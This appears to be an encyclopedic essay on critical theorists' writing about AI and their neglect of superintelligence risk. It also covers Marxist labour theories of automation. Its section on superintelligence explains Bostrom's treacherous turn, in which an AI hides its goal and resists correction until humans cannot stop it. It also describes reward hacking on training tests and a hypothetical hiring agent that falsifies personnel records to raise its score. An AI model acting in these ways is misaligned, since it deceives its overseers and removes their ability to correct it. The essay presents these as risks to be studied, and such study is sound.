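# Contemporary critical theory of AI and its neglect of superintelligence risk

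## What is critical theory, and what is the worry about superintelligence?

Critical theory is a family of social theories that try to explain domination and help to end it. Its best-known branch is the Frankfurt School, a circle of German philosophers and social scientists that formed around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt in the 1930s. Since about 2020, writers in this tradition and in the Marxist, feminist and decolonial criticism close to it have written a good deal about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly about its effects on work, power and culture. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have worried that people may build a machine far more capable than themselves and then fail to control it. Critical theorists seldom discuss that possibility.

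### Critical theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) reserves the capitalised term "Critical Theory" for the Frankfurt School. In its broader sense, the term covers theories that grew out of emancipatory movements, such as feminist, critical race and postcolonial theory.

Max Horkheimer, who took over the institute at the start of the 1930s, wrote the text that nearly everyone in the tradition accepts as its definition. It dates from 1937 and appeared in English as *Traditional and Critical Theory* (1972). It describes traditional theory as what a physicist means by theory. This is a set of linked propositions, a few of them basic and the rest derived, which the scientist checks against the facts and revises when they fail. Applied to history or society, it yields conditional statements, such as that event q will follow from circumstances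 a, b, c and d, but event r will follow if d is absent. Horkheimer did not object to this as a tool and thought any future society would need it.

The complaint was that social scientists who merely record facts accept as given what people have made and could make differently. Human work has shaped cities, villages and even fields and woods, as well as the habits of perception through which an observer sees them. Critical theory "has society itself for its object". Its practitioners think abuses follow from the way society is organised, so they do not set out to cure a single one. They also distrust words like "useful" and "productive" where these carry the standards of the existing order. When studying unemployment, for example, a traditional theorist might estimate how many jobs a new machine will destroy, while a critical theorist in Horkheimer's sense asks why a society arranges its work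 so that a better machine makes people poorer.

This ambition leaves critical theory with a weaker test of its claims. A failed prediction counts against a hypothesis, but Horkheimer conceded that victory or defeat in a political struggle offers only "a vague analogy" to this kind of test. Nor could the theorist simply defer to the oppressed, since the workers' situation was "no guarantee of correct knowledge." Buchanan and Levinson (2025) add in *Theories of Ideology* that if distorted beliefs pervade a society, a theorist who lives in it is not obviously exempt from them.

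The usual reply is immanent critique, which means judging a society by standards it already professes. Horkheimer argued that the ideas of free exchange, free competition and harmony of interests, when followed to their conclusion, count against the economic order they are supposed to justify. Immanent critique partly explains where the critic's standards come from, but it does much less to support the critic's factual claims, which can be wrong like anyone else's.

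Later generations changed the programme considerably, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno became more pessimistic during the war. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) they argued that reason, which was supposed to free people, had narrowed to instrumental reason, the calculation of means to ends, and had become a way of ruling them. Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the second generation, objected that so total a critique of reason left them no rational basis for their own argument. He looked for a standard in ordinary conversation, where speakers have to give one another reasons, and warned that markets and bureaucracies were taking over parts of life that depend on it. Axel Honneth, of the third generation, centred his theory on recognition, the acknowledgement from others that people need in order to relate well to themselves. Among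 current writers, Nancy Fraser has returned to the critique of capitalism and Rahel Jaeggi to immanent critique, while others have taken up race and colonialism, which the founders largely passed over.

A wider field called critical AI studies has also formed outside the Frankfurt School. It borrows from media studies, feminist and decolonial theory, and the sociology of science. Its scholars ask who builds AI systems, whose labour and data go into them, and who is harmed as a result.

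### The lost interest in technology

AI ought to be a natural subject for the Frankfurt School, whose first generation made technology one of its main subjects. But Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, found that contemporary critical theory "has largely ignored technology". Herbert Marcuse argued in 1941 that technology can promote authoritarian rule, citing Nazi Germany as an example. He later argued that no machine is neutral when considered as part of the system of production in which it is used. Walter Benjamin thought that photography and film could break tradition's hold over art. Adorno replied that Benjamin had underrated capitalism's capacity to turn the same inventions into an entertainment industry.

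Delanty and Harris think the break came with Habermas. In a 1968 essay, Habermas treated technology as the technical control of nature, and as more or less neutral so long as it stayed within that domain. He saw social life as based on communication, and technology as outside it. Delanty and Harris think the rise of social media has made this division untenable, and they seem right. Honneth's theory of recognition then left technology out, although people now seek and receive much of their recognition through it. The two exceptions they name are Hartmut Rosa, whose theory of social acceleration includes technology, and Andrew Feenberg, who has spent his career on a critical theory of technology.

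Their finding is the judgment of two well-read participants, not a count of publications. It also dates from March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT's release, and concerns technology in general. Still, it helps explain why so many of the concepts that critical theorists now apply to AI come from Marx or the 1940s, because later generations left them little to use.

### Ideology

Critical theorists are more interested in "hidden coercion" than in domination by open force, which is easy to see. The phrase is from Raymond Geuss, a philosopher and one of the Frankfurt School's closest readers, whom *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes. The main form of hidden coercion is ideology, meaning beliefs or practices that help keep domination in place, usually by making it look natural or neutral. Ideology critique shows how a belief serves domination and what is false or one-sided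 in it.

Those are two separate things to show, and Geuss saw that people confuse them. In a 1981 text, which Eagleton reprinted in *Ideology* (1994), Geuss distinguished three respects in which a belief can be ideological: its content, its function and its origin. Sexist beliefs, which Buchanan and Levinson also use as an example, can be ideological in all three respects at once. Suppose most people in a country think women are naturally unfit for public office.

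- **Content.** The belief passes off a social arrangement as a fact of nature. It is also self-fulfilling, because voters who hold it deny women the experience that they then find lacking.
- **Function.** The belief helps to justify men's hold on power.
- **Origin.** The belief took shape among men who already held the offices, and who could hardly have admitted that this was their reason for holding it.

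Only a belief's content bears directly on whether it is true. A belief can have the function of keeping rulers in power and still be accurate. In Geuss's example, many people might think that their rulers are strong and ruthless and that resistance is futile. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is a mistake that philosophers have long called the genetic fallacy. Geuss held only that a disreputable history is a reason to check a belief with more than the usual care.

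Geuss did allow function and origin to matter in one case. A person may hold a belief only because they do not know what function it serves, or cannot face why they adopted it. If they would give it up on finding out, they were in a sense deluded. But the fault is in that person's grounds, and someone else may hold the same belief on good grounds. This distinction is important for AI because critics often observe that talk of superintelligence suits the companies that sell AI. That is an observation about function, and a forecast that is good for business can also be correct.

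### The worry about superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. The mathematician I. J. Good first stated the idea clearly in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all such activities could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it, a condition that Bostrom's 2014 book quotes in full. Good also wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early.

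The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, worked out what happens if the proviso fails. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplied the two central theses, and Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, put them into a longer argument. With the fourth step restated for present-day systems, it goes like this:

1. Developers build AI systems that outdo people at nearly every intellectual task, including the design of AI.
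2. Those systems help to build their successors, and capability rises faster than people's understanding of it.
3. Greater intelligence does not bring better goals with it. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
4. Training does not reliably give a system the goal its developers intended. It favours behaviour that scores well, and several different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training.
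5. Whatever its final goal, a system will usually do better at it by staying in operation and by keeping the goal unchanged. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. It gives a system with the wrong goal a reason to resist correction.
6. A system that can work this out has reason to behave well for as long as people are able to stop it. Bostrom calls the moment when the good behaviour ends the "treacherous turn".
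7. Once the system is powerful enough, it acts on its own goal, and people lose control of it, possibly for good.

Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to please its sponsor. It finds that the surest method is to turn the sponsor into "a grinning idiot", and it hides this plan until nobody can interfere. It does this without malice. In the summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity's resulting position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas.

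Researchers call such an outcome an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. Alignment is the effort to prevent it at the fourth step by making an AI system pursue the ends its makers or users intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so.

The orthogonality thesis is stronger than it first appears, because by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, which is close to what Horkheimer and Adorno called instrumental reason. A common objection is that a truly intelligent being would see what is right and do it. Bostrom can accept that moral facts exist, and even that a fully rational agent would act on them, and still hold that a highly capable planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis's weakness is that it shows only that a bad pairing of intelligence and goal is possible,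 without indicating how likely it is.

Instrumental convergence is a claim about tendencies, and Bostrom lists exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises. The reasoning also assumes that the agent's goal extends into the future. A system whose goal ends with its present task has much less reason to avoid being switched off afterwards.

The last step needs further premises. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, lists as a separate thesis that the machine would have both the physical and the cognitive means to take control of the earth's resources. Betz concludes that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion which is itself "a serious possibility", a much weaker claim than a prediction. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog,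 identifies another premise, that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over all others. This is open to doubt when several companies are at nearly the same stage of development. But people could lose control even without a single winner, through gradual disempowerment, in which they lose their influence over the economy, culture and state as AI replaces their participation step by step.

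Most of the dispute is therefore about whether training gives systems the goals their developers intend, which depends on how developers build those systems.

### How developers train a language model

Bostrom's early papers discuss designers who engineer a goal system, but developers don't build language models that way. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. Developers feed it enormous amounts of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, so the penalty is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats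 this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a good assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves the model towards the answers that human raters prefer. For recent models they add reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

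At every stage the training signal depends on what the model produces. A model that finds a trick for passing the tests gets the same reward as one that solves the programming problem, unless somebody notices the trick. Developers can examine the model's behaviour afterwards, and to some extent the network's inner workings, but the goal is not written in a line of code that they can look up. This is why the fourth step of the argument still applies to the systems that companies now sell, even though they differ from the machines Bostrom imagined.

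As of December 2026, the leading AI models work as agents that carry out long tasks using software tools, with little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics.

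## What does it mean to treat AI as social power?

Critical theorists who write about AI mostly look at the people around the system, asking who gains power through it, who loses power, and how the loss comes to look normal. In *Politicizing Data*, for instance, Asaro (2023) argues that an ethics of individual responsibility is poorly suited to dealing with power, and calls for theories of technology that start from "systemic power dynamics". The philosophers Rosalie Waelen, Rainer Mühlhoff and Daniel Innerarity have developed this approach in detail, though they disagree about how much of existing AI ethics is worth keeping.

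### Waelen's four kinds of power

By the late 2010s, companies, governments and academics had produced many lists of ethical principles for AI. In 2019, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared 84 of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, privacy in 47, and freedom or autonomy in 34. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt objected that these principles lacked the kind of common aim that unites medical ethics. In *Why AI ethics is a critical theory*, Waelen (2022) replied that they do have one, since each of the main principles protects either emancipation (overcoming social domination) or empowerment (widening what people are able to do).

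Waelen, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Twente, explains how the principles of AI ethics concern power. Transparency matters because people who know what happens to their data can do something about it. Privacy is control over information about oneself. Justice concerns which power relations a society should accept, and trust matters wherever a weaker party has to rely on a stronger one not to abuse its position. Waelen concludes that AI ethics is a critical theory in the broad sense because it is concerned with power and aims to change society as well as describe it.

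Some principles translate into terms of power better than others. Waelen admits that avoiding harm has a looser connection with power, and doesn't treat sustainability or dignity, which appear in 14 and 13 of the lists. The good fit of other principles is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly any harm leaves somebody less able to do something, so nearly any principle against harm defends empowerment. And even if the principles share critical theory's aim, they don't explain how a society produces its abuses, as Horkheimer wanted. Waelen therefore proposes a "power analysis" of how a given system limits people's agency, and suggests borrowing explanations from critical theorists, such as Honneth's account of misrecognition.

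That analysis needs a concept of power, and philosophers have never agreed on one. Waelen follows the political theorist Mark Haugaard, who thinks the search for a single best definition is a mistake. In his view, the various uses of the word share a family resemblance, and a definition is worth keeping if it brings out something the others miss. Waelen keeps four definitions on this basis.

To see how they differ, suppose a supermarket chain buys software that scores job applicants from their CVs and a short recorded interview, and the hiring manager sees only the top tenth.

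Dispositional power is the capacity to bring about significant outcomes. The chain has gained the capacity to turn away ten thousand people in an afternoon, and the applicants have lost the capacity to find out what counted against them or argue with it. The political theorist Peter Morriss, who defended this view of power, warned against two mistakes. One is to think that power exists only while somebody uses it, but the chain keeps its capacity even in a month when it hires nobody. The other, the "vehicle fallacy", is to confuse power with the resources that give rise to it, such as AI technology in Waelen's example.

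Episodic power is power that one party exercises over another. In Robert Dahl's formula, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. An applicant is in B's position when they record the interview four times because they read that smiling raises the score. The rejection better fits Steven Lukes's early definition, in which A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests.

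Systemic power is the control that institutions, laws and social norms have over what individuals can do. If most retailers in a region use the same hiring software, a low score shuts an applicant out of retail work there, although no single employer decided that. If the vendor trained the software on past hiring decisions, it will also tend to repeat whatever kept some groups out before.

Constitutive power, a concept that comes mainly from Michel Foucault, is power that shapes the people subject to it. When AI systems score job applicants, for example, job seekers begin to write, speak and choose courses with the score in mind. Someone who has failed thirty of these screenings may come to believe that they are a poor candidate.

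A measure that addresses one kind of power can leave another unchanged, which is the best reason for keeping all four kinds. A law that gave every applicant a written explanation would restore some dispositional power, but the retailers would still share a supplier. A bias audit might change which people fail, but job seekers would still remake themselves to suit the software.

### Mühlhoff and the alignment of companies

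Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician at Osnabrück University, thinks a bias audit can even do harm. In *The Ethics of AI* (2025), he warns that researchers who look for bias may end up reporting bugs for the vendor for free, unless they also ask why anyone builds systems to automatically treat people unequally.

The book's main concept for the hiring case is "prediction power", the ability of companies to estimate undisclosed facts about almost anyone. An employer might use it to guess whether an applicant is pregnant or takes drugs. Once enough users have revealed such a fact along with their ordinary online traces, a developer can train a model on the connection, and the employer can apply it to an applicant who has not revealed the fact, so the applicant's own caution offers no protection. Developers can usually train the model on anonymous data, so the European Union's data protection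 law, which covers personal data, does little to restrict this step. Mühlhoff therefore argues for "predictive privacy", a protection that belongs to society as a whole and that individuals cannot sign away.

Such predictions can also be self-fulfilling. When employers reject someone because of a predicted risk of substance abuse, that person is more likely to end up in circumstances that lead to it.

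Mühlhoff calls systems like these "Human-Aided AI", because they depend on human thinking that companies collect, often without users noticing. For example, in 2003 the computer scientist Luis von Ahn and colleagues released an online game in which two strangers saw the same picture and scored points by typing the same word for it. In four months, almost 14,000 unpaid players produced nearly 1.3 million labels for some 290,000 images, and Google later took over the game to improve its image search. Mühlhoff contrasts this with "genius AI", the idea that the intelligence sits inside a machine on the other side of a screen. He traces that idea to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine.

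Against this background, Mühlhoff introduces the manifesto that closes the book by writing that AI ethics must "move beyond debates of alignment and promises of technical fixes". *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025) argues that an ambitious ethics would worry about the values of the "(mostly corporate) actors building and deploying AI systems", and that a democratic state would align these actors by regulating the industry. On this view, asking how a system should act to suit human values skips the question of whose values those are. Talk of machines as agents makes the industry's products seem more impressive and draws attention away from the scores and rankings that already affect people. Treating harms as bugs leaves the industry to fix them, when the public might not want the technology at all.

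Much of this is persuasive, but it concerns only one meaning of alignment. In the book, Mühlhoff takes the "value alignment problem" to mean making autonomous machines' moral decisions agree with society's values. Regulating companies does not achieve alignment in the narrower sense of getting a model to do what its developer wants. Even a well-regulated company with admirable values would still have to solve that problem. Strict liability would give the company a strong reason to work on it but would not provide a solution.

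In the manifesto, Mühlhoff is also unusually frank about method. Mühlhoff recommends viewing an AI system as an "assemblage", a network of people, devices, data and business interests, and prefers this view not "because it is truer, but because it opens up a critical viewpoint". Mühlhoff does think it wrong to see machines as autonomous agents, but says so in a parenthesis and mainly objects that the belief is bad for society. In Geuss's terms, this is an objection to the belief's function, not its content. Someone who chooses a description for its political usefulness may also have little occasion to check whether it is still accurate.

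### Innerarity on democracy by recommendation

Innerarity is a political philosopher who holds a chair in AI and democracy at the European University Institute in Florence. He finished *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* ("A Critical Theory of Artificial Intelligence") at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, in what had been Adorno's office. Innerarity (2025) contradicts Waelen's thesis outright, though he doesn't name Waelen when he makes this point. He writes that critical theory is very different from AI ethics and begins where the appeals for responsible AI end. His example is a search engine that is transparent and does not discriminate. It would pass the usual ethical tests, but a private company would still control the public's access to information.

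Waelen could answer that a power analysis is meant to catch exactly this. The two are closer than they sound, since both think that lists of principles are not enough. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, argues that some criticisms of the field fail because the critic practises one kind of AI ethics and judges another, which has different goals. That seems to be part of what happened here.

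Innerarity's central question is who decides when apparently nobody does. In *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview with the Catalan university UOC, he cites a Dutch case. Migrants with a poor command of the language made a mistake, an algorithm flagged it as fraud, and the benefits system turned them down. He says a human official would have understood at once.

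Innerarity worries most about a more ambitious idea, the "democracy of recommendations". Online shops infer what customers want from their clicks and purchases. A government could do the same with citizens' digital traces and dispense with much of the voting and arguing. Such a system would be attractive because it would make suggestions and promise to satisfy people's preferences. But the traces record what people did, often on impulse and as consumers. A person who orders fried chicken every Friday may still want the government to tax it. Democracy also does more than satisfy existing preferences. In a review, *Reseña de Innerarity,D. (2025). Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, Urteaga (2026) reports that Innerarity asks whether democracy is better understood as a shared setting in which people weigh their preferences and sometimes discover them.

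These objections would stand even if the predictions became perfect, since correctly forecasting someone's vote doesn't amount to that person voting. Innerarity (2023) also argues, in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, that machines are unsuited to politics whatever their stage of development. He says politics means deciding in ambiguous and uncertain situations, while algorithms need clear categories and work best with "if… then" rules. This describes many older programs but not language models, whose developers write no such rules for them and which people use all day for vague requests that depend on context. He argues more convincingly in the same article that a democracy owes its ultimate legitimacy to popular authorisation and not to the quality of its decisions.

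The weak argument matters because Innerarity relies on claims about what machines cannot do when he diagnoses "digital hysteria", a condition in which people have wildly inflated expectations of technology and also panic out of proportion to reality. He told the UOC interviewer that his book is "a sedative". In it, he criticises the 2023 open letter in which scientists and technology executives asked for a six-month pause in AI development. If the threat is so grave, he asks, how can six months be enough to neutralise it? This is a good objection to the letter. But calling a fear disproportionate requires some estimate of the danger, and his low estimate depends partly on the view that these systems are much less capable than alarmed people suppose.

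### Who holds the power?

Most of the time, all three authors assume that people, companies, states or social structures hold power and that the machine only carries it. This assumption is common well beyond philosophy. A volume from FEPS (2026), a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, warns of a coming "AI dictatorship" and adds that an alliance of very rich companies with very powerful states would be enough to create one, even without super-intelligence.

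Waelen says openly that describing AI as having power over people does not imply that it has the agency to seek power on purpose. On this view, people use technology as an instrument or a delegate, or it changes power relations without anyone intending it. Yet Waelen also writes that the ethical principles guard against power exercised by means of AI, "or possibly even by AI itself". Waelen doesn't develop the remark, but the definitions of power allow for it, because a capacity to bring about significant outcomes need not belong to a human being or to anything conscious.

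Mühlhoff denies more firmly than the other two that AI systems are agents. He is equally firm that they are not mere tools, and writes that an invention "grows, changes and creates its own objectives and realities". He is describing "function creep", the drift of a technology into uses beyond its original purpose, so the objectives presumably belong to the organisations and habits that grow up around it. Out of context, the quotation could describe a misaligned machine, but Mühlhoff's account has no place for a machine with aims, only for a structure that nobody controls.

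Innerarity goes furthest, saying in the book that the automation of political decisions follows, to some extent, a logic of replacement, in which humans give up deciding and machines can decide for themselves. In the 2023 article, Innerarity concedes that a takeover of democracy "could happen factually", though it would lead to a series of bad decisions. A machine could therefore hold power in Waelen's dispositional sense, at least for as long as people left it in place. It would get that power because people entrusted it with tasks it could not do well. This scenario is much closer to gradual disempowerment than to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

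None of these concessions covers a system that uses a capacity nobody meant to give it, or keeps one that people are trying to take back. When the supermarket's software rejects an applicant, the power is plainly the chain's, even if no manager looks at the file. Suppose instead that the chain puts an AI agent in charge of hiring and rewards it according to how long new staff stay, and that the agent learns to raise its score by altering the personnel records. A critical theorist could correctly trace the agent's deployment to the chain's wish to save on recruiters. But neither the chain nor the vendor wanted the records changed, and it is hard to say whose power the agent is exercising when it changes them. Testing the assumption requires incidents like this, in which an agent acts against the wishes of everyone who deployed it.

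## Is AI automated labour?

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, argues in *The Eye of the Master*, a history of AI that starts long before computers, that AI consists of other people's work. If so, it is easier to believe that AI only carries other people's power. His labour theory of automation holds that inventors design machines, including AI, by imitating an existing division of labour. People first break a job into simple steps, and a machine then takes over the steps. In the book's concluding chapter, *The Automation of General Intelligence*, Pasquinelli (2023) traces AI to the measurement and management of work rather than to a quest to solve the "enigma" of intelligence.

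### Logarithms made like pins

The theory goes back to Adam Smith, who in 1776 credited the division of labour with the invention of machines. His famous example of divided labour was a pin factory. Some years later, the French revolutionary government ordered a vast set of mathematical tables to go with its new decimal measures. Gaspard de Prony, the mathematician in charge, reckoned that even with three or four able colleagues he would not live to finish them. According to the English mathematician Charles Babbage in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), de Prony opened a copy of Smith at random in a bookshop, found the passage on pins and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

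Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people who were good at calculation turned the formulas into starting numbers and checked the results. Between sixty and eighty others only added and subtracted. Nine in ten of them knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. The finished tables filled seventeen large volumes.

Addition is enough because of a technique called the method of differences. The gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. The next gap is therefore 9 + 2 = 11, and the next square is 25 + 11 = 36, which takes no multiplication. Babbage saw that wheels and levers could do these additions too, and he designed his Difference Engine to replace all of de Prony's adders.

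This example suits the labour theory better than any other, because an employer had divided the work until its largest part was mechanical, and a machine to do that part came next. But the employer relied on mathematicians to divide it, and they chose formulas that people who could only add could carry out, so the adders' routine was itself a product of advanced mathematics.

### The price of a skilled hour

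Babbage drew two principles from cases like this. First, dividing labour tends to lead to machines, since a person who does one simple operation all day is likely to think of a better tool for it, and a machine is a set of such tools with one source of power. The second, which later writers named the Babbage principle, concerns wages.

Suppose a job takes ten hours. One of those hours needs a skilled worker, who earns 10 an hour, and anybody can do the other nine for 2 an hour. An employer who gives the whole job to one person must hire somebody capable of the hardest part and pay that person 10 for every hour, 100 in total. An employer who divides the job pays 10 for the skilled hour and 18 for the rest, 28 in total. Dividing the job saves 72 because the employer pays 8 less for each of nine hours, not because anyone works faster.

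Babbage calculated the saving from dividing labour using wages from an English pin factory. Ten people (four men, four women and two children) worked a combined total of just over seven and a half hours to make each pound of pins, at a cost of 12.87 pence. Pay ranged from 4½ pence a day for the boy who twisted the wire for the heads to 72 pence for the man who tinned the pins. If that man had made the whole pound himself at his own rate of pay, and just as quickly, the labour would have cost 46.14 pence. Babbage called this three and three quarter times as much, though his own figures give about 3.6. The principle also applies to mental work. Babbage thought it as wasteful to have an accomplished mathematician do the lowest kind of arithmetic as to have a highly paid needle-temperer turn a wheel.

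Dividing a job also puts a price on each part of it. In the ten-hour example, the employer now knows that a machine for the nine simple hours saves money if it costs less than 18 per job. If the machine costs 1, the whole job costs 11, and the skilled hour makes up ten elevenths of that, so it is the obvious thing to automate next. This is why Pasquinelli treats the division of labour as a measuring instrument as well as a blueprint.

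Babbage was more cautious about the blueprint than his modern reader. He wrote that workmen are good at contriving tools and simplifying processes, but that combining the tools into one machine takes "far other habits". He added that the inventor also needs a wide knowledge of machinery and the ability to make mechanical drawings.

### The general intellect

Marx adopted both principles. In *Capital* he described a factory's workforce as a "collective worker", which can be strong, skilled or attentive as each task requires because different people do different tasks. Pasquinelli (2019), in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, reads this collective worker as the true inventor of the machine. Once the machine exists, the workers encounter their own skill as something that belongs to their employer.

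Pasquinelli connects this with the general intellect, Marx's term for the knowledge and skill of a whole society as a force of production. Marx used the phrase only once, in English, in notebooks from 1857 and 1858. Pasquinelli traces it to the socialist William Thompson, who warned in 1824 that knowledge could become an instrument "detached from labour and opposed to it". In the notebooks Marx speculated that as knowledge built up in machinery, working time would stop being a sensible measure of wealth, and that this would bring down an economy based on that measure. He didn't repeat the prediction in *Capital*, where better machines instead help employers get more out of each working day. If workers used to produce the equivalent of their wages in six hours and now need only four, the employer keeps the product of two more hours. Marx called this gain relative surplus value.

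How much the general intellect mattered to Marx is open to dispute. Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, argues that the passage is mainly about fixed capital, such as machinery, and that its treatment of labour and value is too narrow. But Pasquinelli's history of AI depends on what happened between the Difference Engine and the neural network, not on what Marx meant by a phrase he used once.

### From mental tests to neural networks

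Pasquinelli fills that gap with psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well in one kind of mental test tend to do well in others, and he explained this by a single factor he called general intelligence. Psychologists later extended the mathematics. A person's scores on twenty tests, for example, can be treated as the coordinates of a point in twenty-dimensional space, and a statistician can look for the few directions that account for most of the differences between people.

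Frank Rosenblatt, a trained psychologist, knew these methods. In 1957 he invented the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, which treats an image much as a psychometrician treats a set of test scores. The brightness of each pixel is a coordinate, so the whole image is a point. The perceptron multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. If it wrongly outputs "no", it adds the pixel values to the weights, and if it wrongly outputs "yes", it subtracts them. If a flat boundary between the two kinds of image exists, this procedure finds one given enough examples. Levant (2023), in his review *Matteo Pasquinelli's The Eye of the Master*, gives the example of spotting ships in radar images, a job people did. Pasquinelli calls it the "labour of perception".

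Pasquinelli's link between Rosenblatt and psychometrics is valuable because it corrects the usual story that Rosenblatt simply copied the brain. Pasquinelli also argues that AI inherited the purpose of psychometric tests, which was to rank people, along with their mathematics. That doesn't follow, since physicists use the same algebra for other purposes. Whether a given system reinforces a social hierarchy depends on what its developers trained it on and what its owners use it for.

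The last step in the history is the foundation model, a large model that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A loom can only weave, because its parts embody one particular way of dividing up the work, whereas a single foundation model can translate, describe pictures and write software. Engineers used to study a job and then design a machine for it, but training now does much of the studying and designing. Pasquinelli calls this "the automation of automation" and regards foundation models as the closest approximation so far to a mechanised general intellect.

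This accurately describes how a language model's training begins. In the first phase, developers reward the model for imitating text that millions of people worked to produce.

### Tokens, vectors and model collapse

*The Eye of the Master* won the Deutscher Memorial Prize, an award for Marxist writing. In the prize lecture, *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) compared the labour theory with three rival accounts of what drives automation. Standpoint theories attribute it to social conflict. Marx, for instance, thought one could write a history of the inventions since 1830 as weapons against working-class revolt. Metric theories attribute it to measurement, because new ways of measuring labour suggest new machines. Value theories attribute it to profit, and usually explain little about how a machine works inside. One of Pasquinelli's examples of a value theory is Andreas Malm's argument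 that steam replaced water power in British cotton mills partly because owners could put a steam engine in a town, close to workers they could hold to fixed hours.

Pasquinelli wants to combine all four, and tries this out on language models. Companies charge for text by the token, so he takes the token to be the unit for measuring small pieces of work in AI. He says that workers who now have to buy tokens to do their jobs are paying to automate part of those jobs. A model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that places it in relation to other tokens. From this he derives "vector capital", the form that the value of collective knowledge takes once a company owns it in a model. He defines its size as the ratio between the model's number of parameters and the size of the dataset, and treats this ratio as an index of how much living knowledge has become machine knowledge.

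Tokens are a unit of billing, but they measure labour badly. A token in a routine apology costs the customer as much as a token in a difficult legal argument from the same model. The ratio of training tokens to parameters is an even worse measure of how much human knowledge a company has captured, because engineers can change it nearly a hundredfold for convenience. DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model of 2022 on about 20 tokens per parameter, while Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model of 2024 on nearly 1,900, mainly because it wanted a small model that would be cheap to run.

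The lecture's most interesting claim is that AI contains its own limit. Model collapse is the decline in a model's performance when developers train it on text that earlier models produced. Suppose a phrase occurs in one in a thousand sentences that people write, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. If a developer samples a thousand sentences from the model at random, the chance that none contains the phrase is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If none does, and the developer trains the next model on those sentences alone, the phrase will be missing from that model's training data and from that of its successors. Rare expressions drop out in this way over successive generations, while common ones survive.

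Companies are filling the web with machine-made text, which spoils the training data for their next models. Rob Lucas had already raised this worry in New Left Review's *Unlearning Machines*, where he likened the process to the cycle of misfolded proteins in Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. Pasquinelli adds that text people wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gains value because it is uncontaminated. He compares the problem to the fall in Marx's rate of profit, *p* = *s* / (*c* + *v*), where *s* is surplus value, *c* is spending on machines and materials, and *v* is spending on wages. If 50 on machines and 50 on wages yield a surplus of 50, the rate is 50 percent. If the owner moves 25 from wages to machines and the surplus stays in proportion to wages, the rate falls to 25 percent. In both cases the owners drive out the living labour they depend on. Pasquinelli expects cycles more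 than a final breakdown, because automation can also create new kinds of work.

The limit is less strict than the analogy suggests. In the example, the phrase disappears because the developer threw away the human sentences, and keeping them in the training data would preserve it. Training on machine-made text can also avoid this damage when something independent of the model separates good output from bad, as tests do for computer code. Pasquinelli said in November 2025 that language models were "increasingly struggling to generate consistent outputs" because of model collapse, but models improved greatly over the following year.

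### How much counts as labour?

Reviewers of the book have mostly doubted the step from Babbage's workshops to neural networks. In *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master* (*Critical Inquiry*), Kohlbry (2024) objects that Pasquinelli's account of the perceptron does not "concretely explain" how relations between workers and employers drive the technology. He would want Pasquinelli to show that particular ways of organising a workplace served as the model for particular AI techniques. Kohlbry also notes that Pasquinelli partly concedes the view he attacks by accepting that AI takes its form from artificial neural networks. Lucas finds the same link "less well-developed" than the rest, but thinks Pasquinelli may still be right, at the most abstract level, to see AI as the latest case of machines taking over knowledge that used to belong to workers.

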